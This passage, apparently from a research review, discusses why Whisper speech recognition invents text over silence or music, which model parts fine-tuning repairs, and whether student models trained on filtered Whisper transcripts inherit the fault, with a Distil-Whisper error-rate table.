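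Each setting had only one training run, and Zolkepli picked the best model after comparing all 66 on the benchmark. No independent group appears to have repeated the work yet, although the benchmark, phrase lists and synthetic recordings are public.

The studies also differ in which part of the model they change. Zolkepli found that retraining only the attention layers hardly reduced invented text, but that retraining the feed-forward layers as well, which process each position separately, worked much better. Wang and colleagues greatly reduced invented text by retraining three attention heads, and Aparin and colleagues did so by changing the encoder. A repair that works in one part of the model therefore does not prove that the fault originates there.

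### Models trained on Whisper's transcripts

Developers often use Whisper to create training data for other recognisers. They run it on a large collection of speech and train a new model, called the student, on the transcripts. Invented text would spoil the training data, so they filter the transcripts before training.

*Distil-Whisper* (2023) compares each of Whisper's transcripts with an existing one. It recommends dropping any clip with a word error rate above 10%, a threshold that removed 45.4% of the data. *Fast Streaming Transducer ASR Prototyping via Knowledge Distillation with Whisper* (2024) describes filters that removed 30% of one dataset. One rejected transcript starts with a sentence about a flashlight and ends in a string of repeated letters.

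Zolkepli argues that such filters remove evidence of the fault without fixing it. If Whisper writes "thank you for watching" over music, the filter deletes the clip instead of keeping it with an empty transcript. The student model then has almost no examples where the correct output is empty, so it may also write fluent text for silence.

Only part of this argument rests on measurements. Zolkepli showed that collections cut to fit speech contain very few of these failures, which supports the claim that student models rarely train on them. But none of the five models in the benchmark was a student trained on filtered Whisper transcripts, so inheritance remains a hypothesis.

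The available measurements of a student model are more encouraging, at least on recordings that contain speech. *Distil-Whisper* compares Whisper large-v2 with its student on four sets of long recordings. All figures in the table are percentages except the count of repeated five-word sequences.

| Model | Extra words | Missing words | Wrong words | WER | Repeated sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
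| Whisper large-v2 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 11.7 | 23,792 |
| Its student | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.3 | 11.6 | 18,503 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 18.9 | 28.3 | 7,971 |

The student added fewer words than Whisper and did not drop more, but it got more words wrong. It still produced more than twice as many repeated sequences as wav2vec 2.0, which has no text-generating decoder. These totals don't measure what the student writes when a recording contains no speech.

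A student model may also inherit a fault through its encoder. Distil-Whisper reuses Whisper's encoder unchanged, and Aparin and colleagues found that the encoder's activations partly predict whether a clip will lead to invented text. Filtering the transcripts can't change that encoder.

Other students differ more from Whisper. The student in the streaming study is a transducer, which can output blanks during silence. Zolkepli notes that NVIDIA added non-speech audio to the training of Canary-1B-v2, which also learned from filtered Whisper transcripts. How much, if anything, a student inherits from Whisper probably varies with its design and training data. Running Whisper and its students on the same clips of silence, noise and short spoken answers would measure this directly.
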